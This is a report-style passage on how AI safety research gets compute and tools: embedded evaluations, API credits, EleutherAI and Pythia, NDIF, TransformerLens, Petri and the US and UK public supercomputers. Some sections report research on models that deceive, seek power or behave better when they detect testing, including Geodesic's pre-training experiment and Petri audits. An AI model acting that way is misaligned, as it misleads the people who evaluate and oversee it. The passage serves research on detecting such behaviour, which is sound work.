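OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. API credits do not provide the source code, training data or model checkpoints (copies saved during training) that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists among the material on offer.

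Critics said that OpenAI had still not kept its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but judged the access well short of an employee's.

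There is no sign that these commitments widened access for researchers on the credit programmes. The companies choose their embedded evaluators, and the announced places went to established organisations. The programme terms above date from before September, however, and may have changed since. METR and Apollo plan to publish their findings, so other researchers may benefit indirectly from reading about evidence from inside the companies, but they will not be able to run their own experiments on it.

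### After the credits run out

Neither company says in its programme description how many awards it has made or how many papers resulted. This makes output harder to judge than at CAIS, which at least published yearly totals. Searching papers for acknowledgements of the credits would give only a minimum count, because some authors may not have mentioned them.

The credits do not include a salary, so the credits alone are unlikely to keep anyone in the field. The companies' programme descriptions do not cover what recipients did afterwards.

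Credits also leave no equipment behind. A researcher can publish test questions and code, but anyone who reruns the 100 agent tasks at list price pays the same $900. They can repeat the test exactly only while the company still offers that version of the model. Anthropic makes some retired models available on request, at the standard price.

Recipients who want to continue must pay, apply again or find another funder, though some research grants now include credits. A new organisation is unlikely to emerge from $1,000 in credits, and OpenAI requires applicants to have an institution already. A more plausible lasting benefit is that a newcomer uses the credits to get a first result, which helps them win a fellowship or a larger grant.

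Anthropic could measure how often its credits lead people to stay in safety research. It receives thousands of applications a month, so it presumably turns down many proposals about as good as those it accepts. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery and check two years later which of them were still doing safety research.

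## EleutherAI: from a volunteer group with donated compute to a research institute

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that began as a group of volunteers on Discord, an online chat service. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. The volunteers had no institutional support, but Google and the cloud company CoreWeave gave them enough compute to train some of the largest public language models of the time.

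According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), most of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from fields other than machine learning. Safety was one of their motives. In an account of its first year, EleutherAI argued that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models, so outsiders need large models they can study themselves.

### Google's chips and GPT-J

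Leahy already had free use of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for AI, through the company's TPU Research Cloud programme. He had used them for an earlier project on GPT-2. The group didn't expect to get far with them. Members collected the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, and trained two small models called GPT-Neo. They thought of the models as practice, so they left them in storage for several months.

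CoreWeave had promised EleutherAI GPUs, but a global shortage delayed them, so Ben Wang and others used idle TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They released it in June 2021. The run took about five weeks, according to InfoQ (2021), and covered 402 billion tokens. TPU time can't be converted exactly to GPU-hours, but EleutherAI later trained a slightly larger model on three-quarters as much text in 33,500 A100-hours. At that rate, GPT-J would have taken about 39,000 A100-hours, slightly more than an average project could have had in a year on the CAIS cluster.

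GPT-J performed about as well as OpenAI's model of similar size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, EleutherAI reports accuracy of 69.7% for GPT-J, 70.3% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 76.2% for the full GPT-3.

It is unclear what Google wanted in return. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, called Google's support "quite mysterious", since EleutherAI had published its reasons for releasing models and Google had not. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed. EleutherAI thanked Google's engineers for early access to a test version of a new TPU service, so Google may have gained testers and a public demonstration of its chips.

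### CoreWeave and GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's terms were more explicit. In January 2021 it agreed to provide enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In exchange, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands, and EleutherAI had already planned to do the last two.

The cluster was ready only in the second half of 2021. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe 12 servers with eight A100s each, on which they achieved 117 trillion operations a second per GPU. That was not much for the original goal:

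days of training = total operations / (GPUs × operations per second × 86,400)

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so 96 GPUs at that speed would have needed roughly 320 days. EleutherAI instead trained a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The run was under way by early November 2021 and ended in late January. If the 96 GPUs ran throughout those 11 weeks, they used about 177,000 GPU-hours. The figure may be lower because the run crashed more than once when volunteers forgot to move saved files before the disk filled up.

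CoreWeave gained a product as well as publicity. It launched a service called goose.ai with Anlatan, a company that makes AI storytelling software. The service offered GPT-NeoX-20B to customers a week before EleutherAI released the weights in February 2022. Wes Brown, an engineer who had helped with the cluster's network, later built the infrastructure for goose.ai.

### How Pythia works as a research resource

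By the end of 2022, other developers had released larger models, and GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from being the largest freely available language model to being tied for sixth largest. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for access and that it could turn to studying how models work. Its main resource for this was Pythia, a set of 16 models designed for studying how a model's behaviour forms during training.

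A finished model shows only the end of training. Comparing models from different developers doesn't help much either, because they differ in data, data order and training settings as well as size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) kept the first three as constant as they could. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then trained the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

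They saved each model 154 times. These checkpoints start before any training, continue at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, so it is easy to work out how much text a checkpoint had seen:

tokens seen = step × 2,097,152

The checkpoint at step 65,000, for example, had been trained on 136 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues also released a tool that reproduces the exact text used in each training step. A researcher can therefore check whether a model could answer a question before it was trained on a particular document, or only afterwards. Among earlier sets of models, GPT-Neo came closest to allowing this, with at least 30 checkpoints per model.

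Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, donated the compute for training, and CoreWeave supplied some for testing the models. Training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours. Biderman and colleagues trained two versions of the set, then retrained both because the settings in the first round had been slightly inconsistent. That brought the total to 544,280 A100-hours, almost a quarter of what the CAIS cluster could provide in a year at its full size. At the late-2026 median price for this generation of GPU, that much compute would cost about $870,000.

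| Model | Released | Compute from | A100-hours | What the supplier gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | Google | About 39,000 (equivalent) | Unexplained; perhaps testers for a new service |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | CoreWeave | About 177,000 | Publicity and a model for goose.ai |
| Pythia | December 2022, revised March 2023 | Stability AI | 544,280 | Not stated; perhaps closer ties with researchers |

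Stability AI's gain is the least clear. Shivanshu Purohit, who co-wrote Pythia, worked there, and the company had already hired most of the EleutherAI members who knew how to build image generators.

Using Pythia takes far less compute than training it did. With one desktop GPU, a researcher can run the 6.9-billion-parameter model and study a training run that took 33,500 A100-hours. One donation to EleutherAI thus helped researchers who never had an account on Stability AI's machines.

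### Two results from 2023

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. They expected this because the model would have had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The training run contained about 146 million sequences.

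If memorised sequences occur at a constant average rate of λ per batch, the probability of finding k of them in one batch follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts for the 12-billion-parameter models fitted this distribution very closely, which suggests that the order of the text had little effect on memorisation. A developer therefore can't stop a model from memorising private text by placing that text early in training. Biderman and colleagues still suggested placing it early, so that the developer has a better chance of noticing memorisation before the run ends.

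They also measured how much a model's accuracy depends on how often it has seen a term. They gave the models multiplication problems, with four worked examples in each prompt, and compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers in the training text with accuracy on the rarest tenth. In the largest model, the gap grew from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 47 at step 65,000 and 76 at the end of training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it grew only from 8 to 13. The paper describes a marked change after step 65,000, but the largest model's gap had already reached 29 points by step 39,000, so the change looks more gradual for multiplication.

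Both findings come from models that are small by current standards, so they may not hold for the largest ones. Researchers have continued to use Pythia, although it is hard to say how many. *Hidden Holes* (2024) studied the topology of language models, including Pythia. In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed Pythia among the families whose developers release training data and code as well as weights. The list also includes newer families such as OLMo, which may suit some studies better.

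### Why EleutherAI began paying people

EleutherAI almost came to an end between the releases of GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. From April to July 2022 its members led very little research as a group, and some wondered whether it was over. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an AI alignment company. Louis Castricato was building CarperAI, which started as a laboratory within EleutherAI and develops tools for training models on human feedback. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, where Gao continued his alignment research. Other members also left to follow the work elsewhere.

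Stella Biderman, who led Pythia, concluded that EleutherAI could not keep people if it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. She spent the summer planning a reorganisation. She moved new projects, including Pythia, into public Discord channels and helped contributors find funding to work on them part-time. Stability AI provided what EleutherAI called critical support.

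In early 2023, EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute. In its announcement, EleutherAI said that most contributors could not sustain research on top of a 40-hour working week, and that more than 20 of its regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner ran the institute, and its board included Leahy and Colin Raffel, a professor at the University of North Carolina. EleutherAI said its funding came from charitable donations and grants, but did not name the donors in the announcement. Its earlier supporters included Google, CoreWeave, Stability AI, the cloud company Lambda Labs and the investor Nat Friedman.

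### What the compute did and did not do

EleutherAI could not have trained these models without donated compute. The GPU shortage delayed its largest model for months, even though the code was nearly ready. Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability there, said she "definitely couldn't have done" much of her research without EleutherAI's compute and volunteers.

She also mentioned the volunteers, who may have mattered as much. They wrote the training code, assembled the Pile and spent two weeks getting CoreWeave's network to work. The goal of reproducing GPT-3 attracted them, and joining was easy because anyone could read a project's discussions and offer help. Members usually ran small experiments on their own and requested shared GPUs once a project had gained momentum. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or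 led projects within weeks. This is an anecdote from insiders, but neither CAIS's cluster nor OpenAI's credits were ever as open to people without an institution.

The lull of 2022 is the best evidence that compute was not enough. EleutherAI attributes it to departures and unpaid work rather than a lack of GPUs, and activity recovered once the group had reorganised and more people had funding for their time. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from pay. Google also lent TPUs to people other than Leahy, and a fair test of the programme would include those who built nothing lasting with them.

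### The objection to releasing models

People who worry about AI risk have reason to regret some of this work, because anyone can build on an open model, including people with no interest in safety, and each release may speed up competition. Clark saw GPT-J as a sign that more and more groups would develop and spread AI in their own ways. GPT-NeoX-20B was launched commercially before its public release, which suggests the concern was reasonable.

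Black and colleagues replied that keeping weights private doesn't do enough to prevent misuse but does prevent most outsiders from studying large models. They also argued that small models are not an adequate substitute, because some capabilities appear only above a certain size. I find this more convincing about access than about speed. Larger open models arrived within months, so EleutherAI probably didn't accelerate the field much, but researchers also wouldn't have had to wait long for a large model to study. Pythia is easier to defend because its value lies in the checkpoints and the record of the training data, and its models performed only about as well as existing ones of the same size.

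EleutherAI's members disagreed about openness. Conjecture's founders wanted an organisation that could withhold dangerous information. Phang and colleagues accepted that a group working in public cannot vet every discussion as carefully as it vets a model release, and said EleutherAI relied on community norms.

### EleutherAI in 2026 and the five tests

EleutherAI is still doing research more than five years after Google first provided it with TPUs, so it meets the test of outlasting its first support. In November 2026, it reported 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. That is fewer than the 20 or more full-time researchers it reported in 2023, but the earlier figure may have included people employed by other organisations, so the staff may not have shrunk.

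EleutherAI's safety research includes safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, which is directly relevant to the objection to releasing models. It also studies whether models deceive people or notice when someone is testing them. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text. It runs a mentored summer research programme.

EleutherAI easily passes the test of published papers. It counted 28 in the 18 months before it became an institute and now claims more than 200. It also claims over 100 million model downloads, though one person or automated system can download a model many times. Researchers can still get the Pythia checkpoints, and EleutherAI lists its training software, GPT-NeoX, among its current work.

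The evidence on whether people stayed in the field is good but selective. By early 2023 Conjecture had 18 full-time staff and CarperAI had 13. However, EleutherAI mostly describes the later careers of its successful members. CarperAI is also not mainly a safety organisation, nor is MedARC, a medical AI group that another member founded. A fair count would need to follow everyone who contributed regularly in 2020 and 2021.

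EleutherAI had also found other funders by 2023, so it meets the criterion of no longer relying on its first donor. It is less clear who pays its staff and supplies its compute in 2026, or whether it could again train models on the scale of Pythia.

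## Shared research tools: the National Deep Inference Fabric and open-source software

A researcher with one desktop GPU can run most of the Pythia models, but the largest open-weight models have more than 50 times as many parameters as such a GPU can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on a large model already loaded on someone else's server. Other shared tools are free software packages that save each researcher from writing the same code.

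NDIF began in May 2024 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which gave the amount as $9 million. David Bau of Northeastern University in Boston directs it. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois supplies the GPUs.

Bau's team recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers to see how far the research had fallen behind available models (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The median open-weight model released in 2024 was 10.3 times as large as the median model studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020. Lack of compute is probably one reason, but researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to understand.

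### How a remote experiment works

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, a standard program for building neural networks. One technique they can use is activation patching, which helps them find where a model keeps certain information, such as facts about landmarks. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, one prompt is about the city where the Colosseum is and another is about the city where the Louvre is. When the activations at the end of the Louvre's name are replaced with copies of those at the end of the Colosseum's name, the model answers "Rome" for the Louvre, which suggests that the copied activations carried the information about the landmark.

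The experiment runs on NDIF as follows:

1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model to the researcher's computer. The outline gives the names and dimensions of the layers but leaves out the parameters.
2. NNsight records the researcher's instructions without running them. It turns them into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and the points in the model where each one reads or replaces an activation.
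3. The researcher adds a setting for remote execution, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF.
4. A server that already holds the model runs the prompts through it and carries out the operations at the listed points.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use an activation from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass. A researcher's changes don't alter the shared copy of the model that other people use.

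Researchers can calculate gradients and train small add-ons to a model in the same way. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues call white-box access, but it covers only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models without revealing the parameters. Anthropic had already built an internal system called Garçon for inspecting large models remotely, although each user needed a separate copy of the model.

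### What a laptop can replace

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes of GPU memory at two bytes each. Eleven A100s could just hold them and would cost about $209,000 at the price Khandelwal and colleagues quote. These GPUs often come in servers of eight, so a researcher would more likely rent two servers, for about $26 an hour at the late-2026 median price. They would also have to write or adapt software to divide the model between the servers. With NDIF, they need an internet connection and a laptop that can run Python.

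Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, both through NDIF and on a cluster machine with four H100s. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model on the cluster | 6.0 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
| Setting up through NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One run on the cluster | 0.33 seconds | 1.99 seconds |
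| One run through NDIF | 1.00 second | 2.37 seconds |
| Runs after which the cluster is faster overall | 9 | 114 |

The paper claims that NDIF improves running times for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This is true only if loading time is included, because the runs themselves took longer through NDIF at every model size tested. Someone who already has four H100s and plans hundreds of runs therefore gains little speed. For a researcher with no GPUs, a delay of less than a second hardly matters.

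Researchers can share a model because most interpretability experiments use it for only a few seconds. On an ordinary cluster, a researcher reserves whole GPUs and leaves them idle while reading results or fixing a bug. NDIF can run other people's experiments during that time. In a test with up to 100 simulated users, the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one at a time. If 20 people each submitted a two-second experiment at once, the last would wait about 40 seconds. But the simulated requests were very short, so a few users with long experiments could cause much longer delays.

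### NDIF in 2026

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, in an unofficial copy from June 2026, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. The total is 32 GPUs, an eighth as many as the CAIS cluster had at full size. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight together can hold the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but not DeepSeek R1, with its 671 billion parameters, at the same time. This may be why the list marks both models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which presumably means ready to use immediately.

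These models are fairly old. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In autumn 2025, NDIF recruited researchers to test a system for loading other models on request, but the size of its servers still limits which models it can run. Mistral Large 4, which Hugging Face's software began to support in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

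Access is much easier to get than it was at CAIS. A researcher signs up for a free key and doesn't need a project proposal, a professor or a safety topic. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Elsewhere, NDIF describes its hosted models as open for public use, so it is unclear how strictly it applies this condition. The Workbench web application also lets people run some experiments without writing code.

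It is hard to tell how many people use the servers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. The June copy of NDIF's home page also lists more than 110 papers and 1,200 Discord members. However, a paper can cite NNsight without using it, and researchers can run NNsight on their own GPUs. A monthly count of accounts that ran remote experiments would be more useful.

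### Software for running experiments and audits

TransformerLens, created by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, is for researchers who want to study a model on a GPU they already have. It gives matching names to the same parts of different models, so a researcher can reuse an experiment on another model with few changes. A commenter on Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it in 2025, including work from Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall, who created the interpretability teaching materials for the ARENA training programme, called it invaluable to the programme.

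Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates safety audits. A researcher describes a situation to test, such as one that might lead a model to deceive its user. An auditor model then plays out the situation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 of these descriptions on each of 14 frontier models. Most small teams could not work through anywhere near that many combinations (1,554) by hand.

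Petri saves labour but not API fees, because the researcher may have to pay for the auditor and the judge as well as the model under test. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Version 3 has an add-on that makes scenarios more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software from the model's real deployment. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 has been tested with Petri, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

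The Institute's Inspect is a more general tool for building and running evaluations. A researcher supplies the tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the tasks on models from different companies, so the researcher doesn't have to rewrite a test for each company's API. The sources on this topic contain better evidence of use for Petri and TransformerLens than for Inspect, though there is no reliable count of current users for either.

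### Who pays for upkeep

TransformerLens has changed hands twice. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, became its main maintainer in April 2024, at first part-time. He recalled in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many proposed changes had been waiting quite some time for a reply. Within a month, he and about 20 contributors had added around 30 of them.

In 2025 Meyer asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of his work and $3,000 for a junior colleague. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

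Jonah Larson, another software engineer, took over in February 2026. Larson (2026) says in *TransformerLens 3.0* that Meyer needed to step back but does not give a reason. The funding had been due to run out weeks earlier, which may be a coincidence. TransformerLens still listed both men as maintainers in June.

Meyer's request works out at $60,000 a year, which is low for an experienced engineer. The *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) of OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning data, puts the cost of a general developer at $140,000 to $160,000 a year. OpenRefine's managers doubted that the funding now available would support such a post. They found that funders prefer clearly defined technical work with milestones, and fixing bugs and answering users' questions rarely fits that description. Meyer's appeal did include a defined product, a redesign of how TransformerLens loads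 models, alongside general support.

In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that other companies and governments would see the results as neutral. This is sensible because Petri compares Claude with its competitors' models. But Meridian must now find money for engineers whom Anthropic could easily have paid, and Anthropic's announcement includes no budget for them.

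### How tools break

In earlier versions of TransformerLens, someone had to rewrite each new type of model inside the library and check that the copy gave the same answers as the original. Support for new models lagged, and small differences between copy and original caused bugs. Version 3, released in April 2026, was redesigned to use the original code from Hugging Face, whose library many developers use to publish models. A short adapter specifies where TransformerLens can find each part of a model. According to Meyer, version 2 supported 200 models, while Larson gives 9,000 for version 3.

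The change created new work for users. Earlier versions adjusted a model's parameters when loading it, but version 3's new loader leaves them as published. Researchers who move an old experiment to the new loader can therefore get different activations unless they switch on a compatibility mode. At its release, the new loader also lacked the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs, which people need to study large models. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove the old loader.

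TransformerLens now depends more heavily on Hugging Face's transformers library, which changes often. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October. New types of model still need adapters, but Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft them. If the tool works well, one maintainer could keep up with many more models.

### What would remain without the first funder

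NDIF and the software packages have already helped to produce papers, and NDIF's output is likely to grow as more researchers learn to use it. It is harder to establish whether these researchers stay in AI safety. Many may never have intended to work on safety, since NDIF serves every field that studies AI and runs workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF's own staff are easier to trace. It lists three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside the professors.

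Those posts give NDIF an advantage over TransformerLens, but they depend on a grant that ends on 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov, a database of US government awards. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6.2 million of the announced $9 million. Over four years, the full amount would average $2.25 million a year, less than CAIS spent on its cluster in 2023. However, the award may not cover the full cost of NCSA's machines, which are also part of NSF's computing programme. NDIF therefore relies on NSF for both its main grant and its GPUs, and has yet to show that another funder would take over.

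NNsight would probably survive the end of the grant in some form. Its code is public, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* dates the latest changes to both NNsight and the server software to May 2026. Another university could install the server software, but it would still need the GPUs, and engineers to keep them running, before anyone could study a 405-billion-parameter model from a laptop.

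TransformerLens has gone further towards independence, since it has continued after its founder's involvement ended and one main maintainer stepped down, but it has not become an organisation with a secure budget. Petri is backed by an organisation, Meridian, which had been in charge for only about six months by November 2026, too short a time to tell whether it can pay for the upkeep.

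## Public supercomputers: the US and UK national AI research resources

NDIF relies on a supercomputing centre that the US government supports. Researchers can also apply directly for time on public machines, through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the US and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in the UK. Both schemes serve all kinds of AI research, so safety researchers compete for time with researchers working on problems such as drug discovery and fusion reactor design, unless someone reserves capacity for safety work.

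### The US pilot

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. It has no machine of its own, so it matches projects with computing time from government agencies and companies, such as hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, or credits for a commercial cloud. FedScoop reported that at the launch Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI directed its much smaller contribution at safety and societal impact. SiliconANGLE (2024) put that contribution at up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, equal to 1,000 awards from the company's own programme.

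The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, one of the participating centres, sets out the terms in its guide, *NAIRR Program*. Researchers who apply by the 15th of the month get a decision by the end of that month, and each award lasts 12 months. According to Granted AI, a grants database, independent peer reviewers assess scientific merit and technical feasibility, and projects must produce open, publishable results.

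The size of an award depends on the machine or service. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects. Spread evenly over 800, the computing time that Nvidia and Microsoft promised would be worth $55,000 per project, somewhat more than the average at CAIS. This estimate is rough because it leaves out later contributions and the public supercomputers. In May 2024, 27 of the first 35 projects were assigned to NSF-funded machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Reviewers had endorsed 50 projects by then, but NSF's director said there were not yet enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

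### Isambard-AI and the UK's application routes

The UK's main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. Running all of them for a year would provide 47.7 million GPU-hours, 21 times as many as the CAIS cluster at its full size, and on faster chips. A smaller machine at Cambridge, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. A new Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced it in the scheme in October 2026.

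UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, handles most applications. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describe these routes:

| Route | Intended for | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs running non-stop, at the maximum | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | Open |
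| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | Open |
| Innovator | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 | Closed in January |
| AI Open Access | Projects in chosen fields of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 160 | Closed in July |

Gateway is the most realistic route for a small safety team. A full award provides about as many GPUs as an average CAIS project could have had, but only for three months. The same compute would cost about $23,500 at the March 2026 contract price for an H100, and could repeat the Pythia-1B run 13 times. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask for another 50%.

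UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* explains how staff choose among Gateway applications. One member of the delivery team reads each proposal and checks how it uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it supports government priorities. Staff then sort the applications into three tiers. They give hours to the top tier first, favouring people who have not used the AIRR before and choosing partly by lottery when there aren't enough hours for everyone. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, also partly by lottery. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within a month of applying.

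The larger awards involve more scrutiny. Two experts reviewed each Innovator application, according to Startup Mag. UKRI also expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back most of the hours.

### The share that goes to safety

NSF said at the launch that the pilot would initially support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with applications in areas such as healthcare. Argonne's guide groups safety with reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas. This category is broad enough to include work that has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI, such as keeping medical data private. NSF does not break down its total of 800 projects by subject, so the share that went to safety is unclear.

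Safety researchers have received some awards. One of the first 35 went to a team at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, that wanted to make image-and-text models follow safety rules in uses such as self-driving cars. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a paper on making language models' safety training more robust, credits two NAIRR awards with different numbers, so at least some teams can get support more than once. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines how alignment training can lead a model to depart from its task without telling the user, credits both NAIRR and a research agency of the US intelligence services for support.

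The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) reserves capacity for safety by guaranteeing the AI Security Institute dedicated access to the AIRR and letting the Institute allocate it, but does not specify a percentage. Engineers had planned for the Institute from the beginning, and *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes the access controls and cybersecurity that its work requires.

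Isambard-AI has less remaining capacity suited to safety research than its size implies. The UK government budgeted up to 8 million GPU-hours for AI Open Access, about 17% of what the machine could provide in a year. But UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists priority fields for those hours that include materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research, but not AI safety. A safety team could perhaps apply under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", though that would stretch the term. Start-ups backed by a government investment fund can also receive up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

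Gateway is more open to safety research, since UKRI's suggested topics include explainable algorithms that resist adversarial attacks. Outside safety researchers can get a small allocation through Gateway, but their best chance of a large one is probably through the AI Security Institute, which also runs a separate grant fund.

Canada has reserved money, instead of machine time, for AI safety research. Its government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, for an AI safety programme. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each. She does not mention compute, so the researchers may have had to find it elsewhere or pay for it from their grants.

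### An experiment on what models read

Geodesic Research, a British nonprofit, used Isambard-AI to study whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave dangerously. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and the text used in this stage includes plenty of science fiction. A model trained on many stories about deceitful machines might imitate them once it learns that it is an AI.

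The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how Geodesic worked with the AI Security Institute to test whether text about AI in the training data changes how models behave. The researchers trained open language models from scratch so that they could control all the text. They added fake news, research articles and fiction to the pre-training data, showing AI behaving either well or badly. Bad examples produced models that were deceptive and sought power, while good examples had the opposite effect. Positive stories about AI had a strong effect even when they made up just 0.1% of the data.

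In a training run as long as Pythia's, 0.1% of the data would be about 300 million tokens. Generating that much text with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $6,000 at list price, although a cheaper model might be good enough. Training costs more, because the researchers need a separate run for every mixture of text. They can't fine-tune an existing model instead, because its developer's data would already have shaped it.

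Each training run for a model the size of Pythia-6.9B would take roughly 7,300 H100-hours, assuming the H100's speedup over the A100 is the same as it was for Pythia-1B. Comparing three such models, one trained on good examples, one on bad examples and one on neither, would take about 21,800 H100-hours, more than twice a Gateway award. A team could fit the same comparison into a Gateway award by using 1-billion-parameter models, but the result might not hold for larger ones.

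Geodesic's finding matters because it suggests a cheap addition to companies' existing training methods. Bristol reports that major AI companies have since begun to publish on safety in pre-training. The main uncertainty is whether the effect lasts. In its announcement, Geodesic argued that later reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. Its researchers now want to learn how to make good behaviour from pre-training persist through that stage.

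A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), needed support from several organisations. The AI Security Institute gave the team access to Isambard-AI, and staff at Bristol helped to fix technical problems. OpenAI and Anthropic donated API credits, which the team used to generate training text and score the models' answers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided philanthropic support. The team wrote in the acknowledgements that the work was "made possible only by" the Institute's grant of access. This is plausible for research that involves so much training, although acknowledgements tend to be generous.

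### Researchers without an institution

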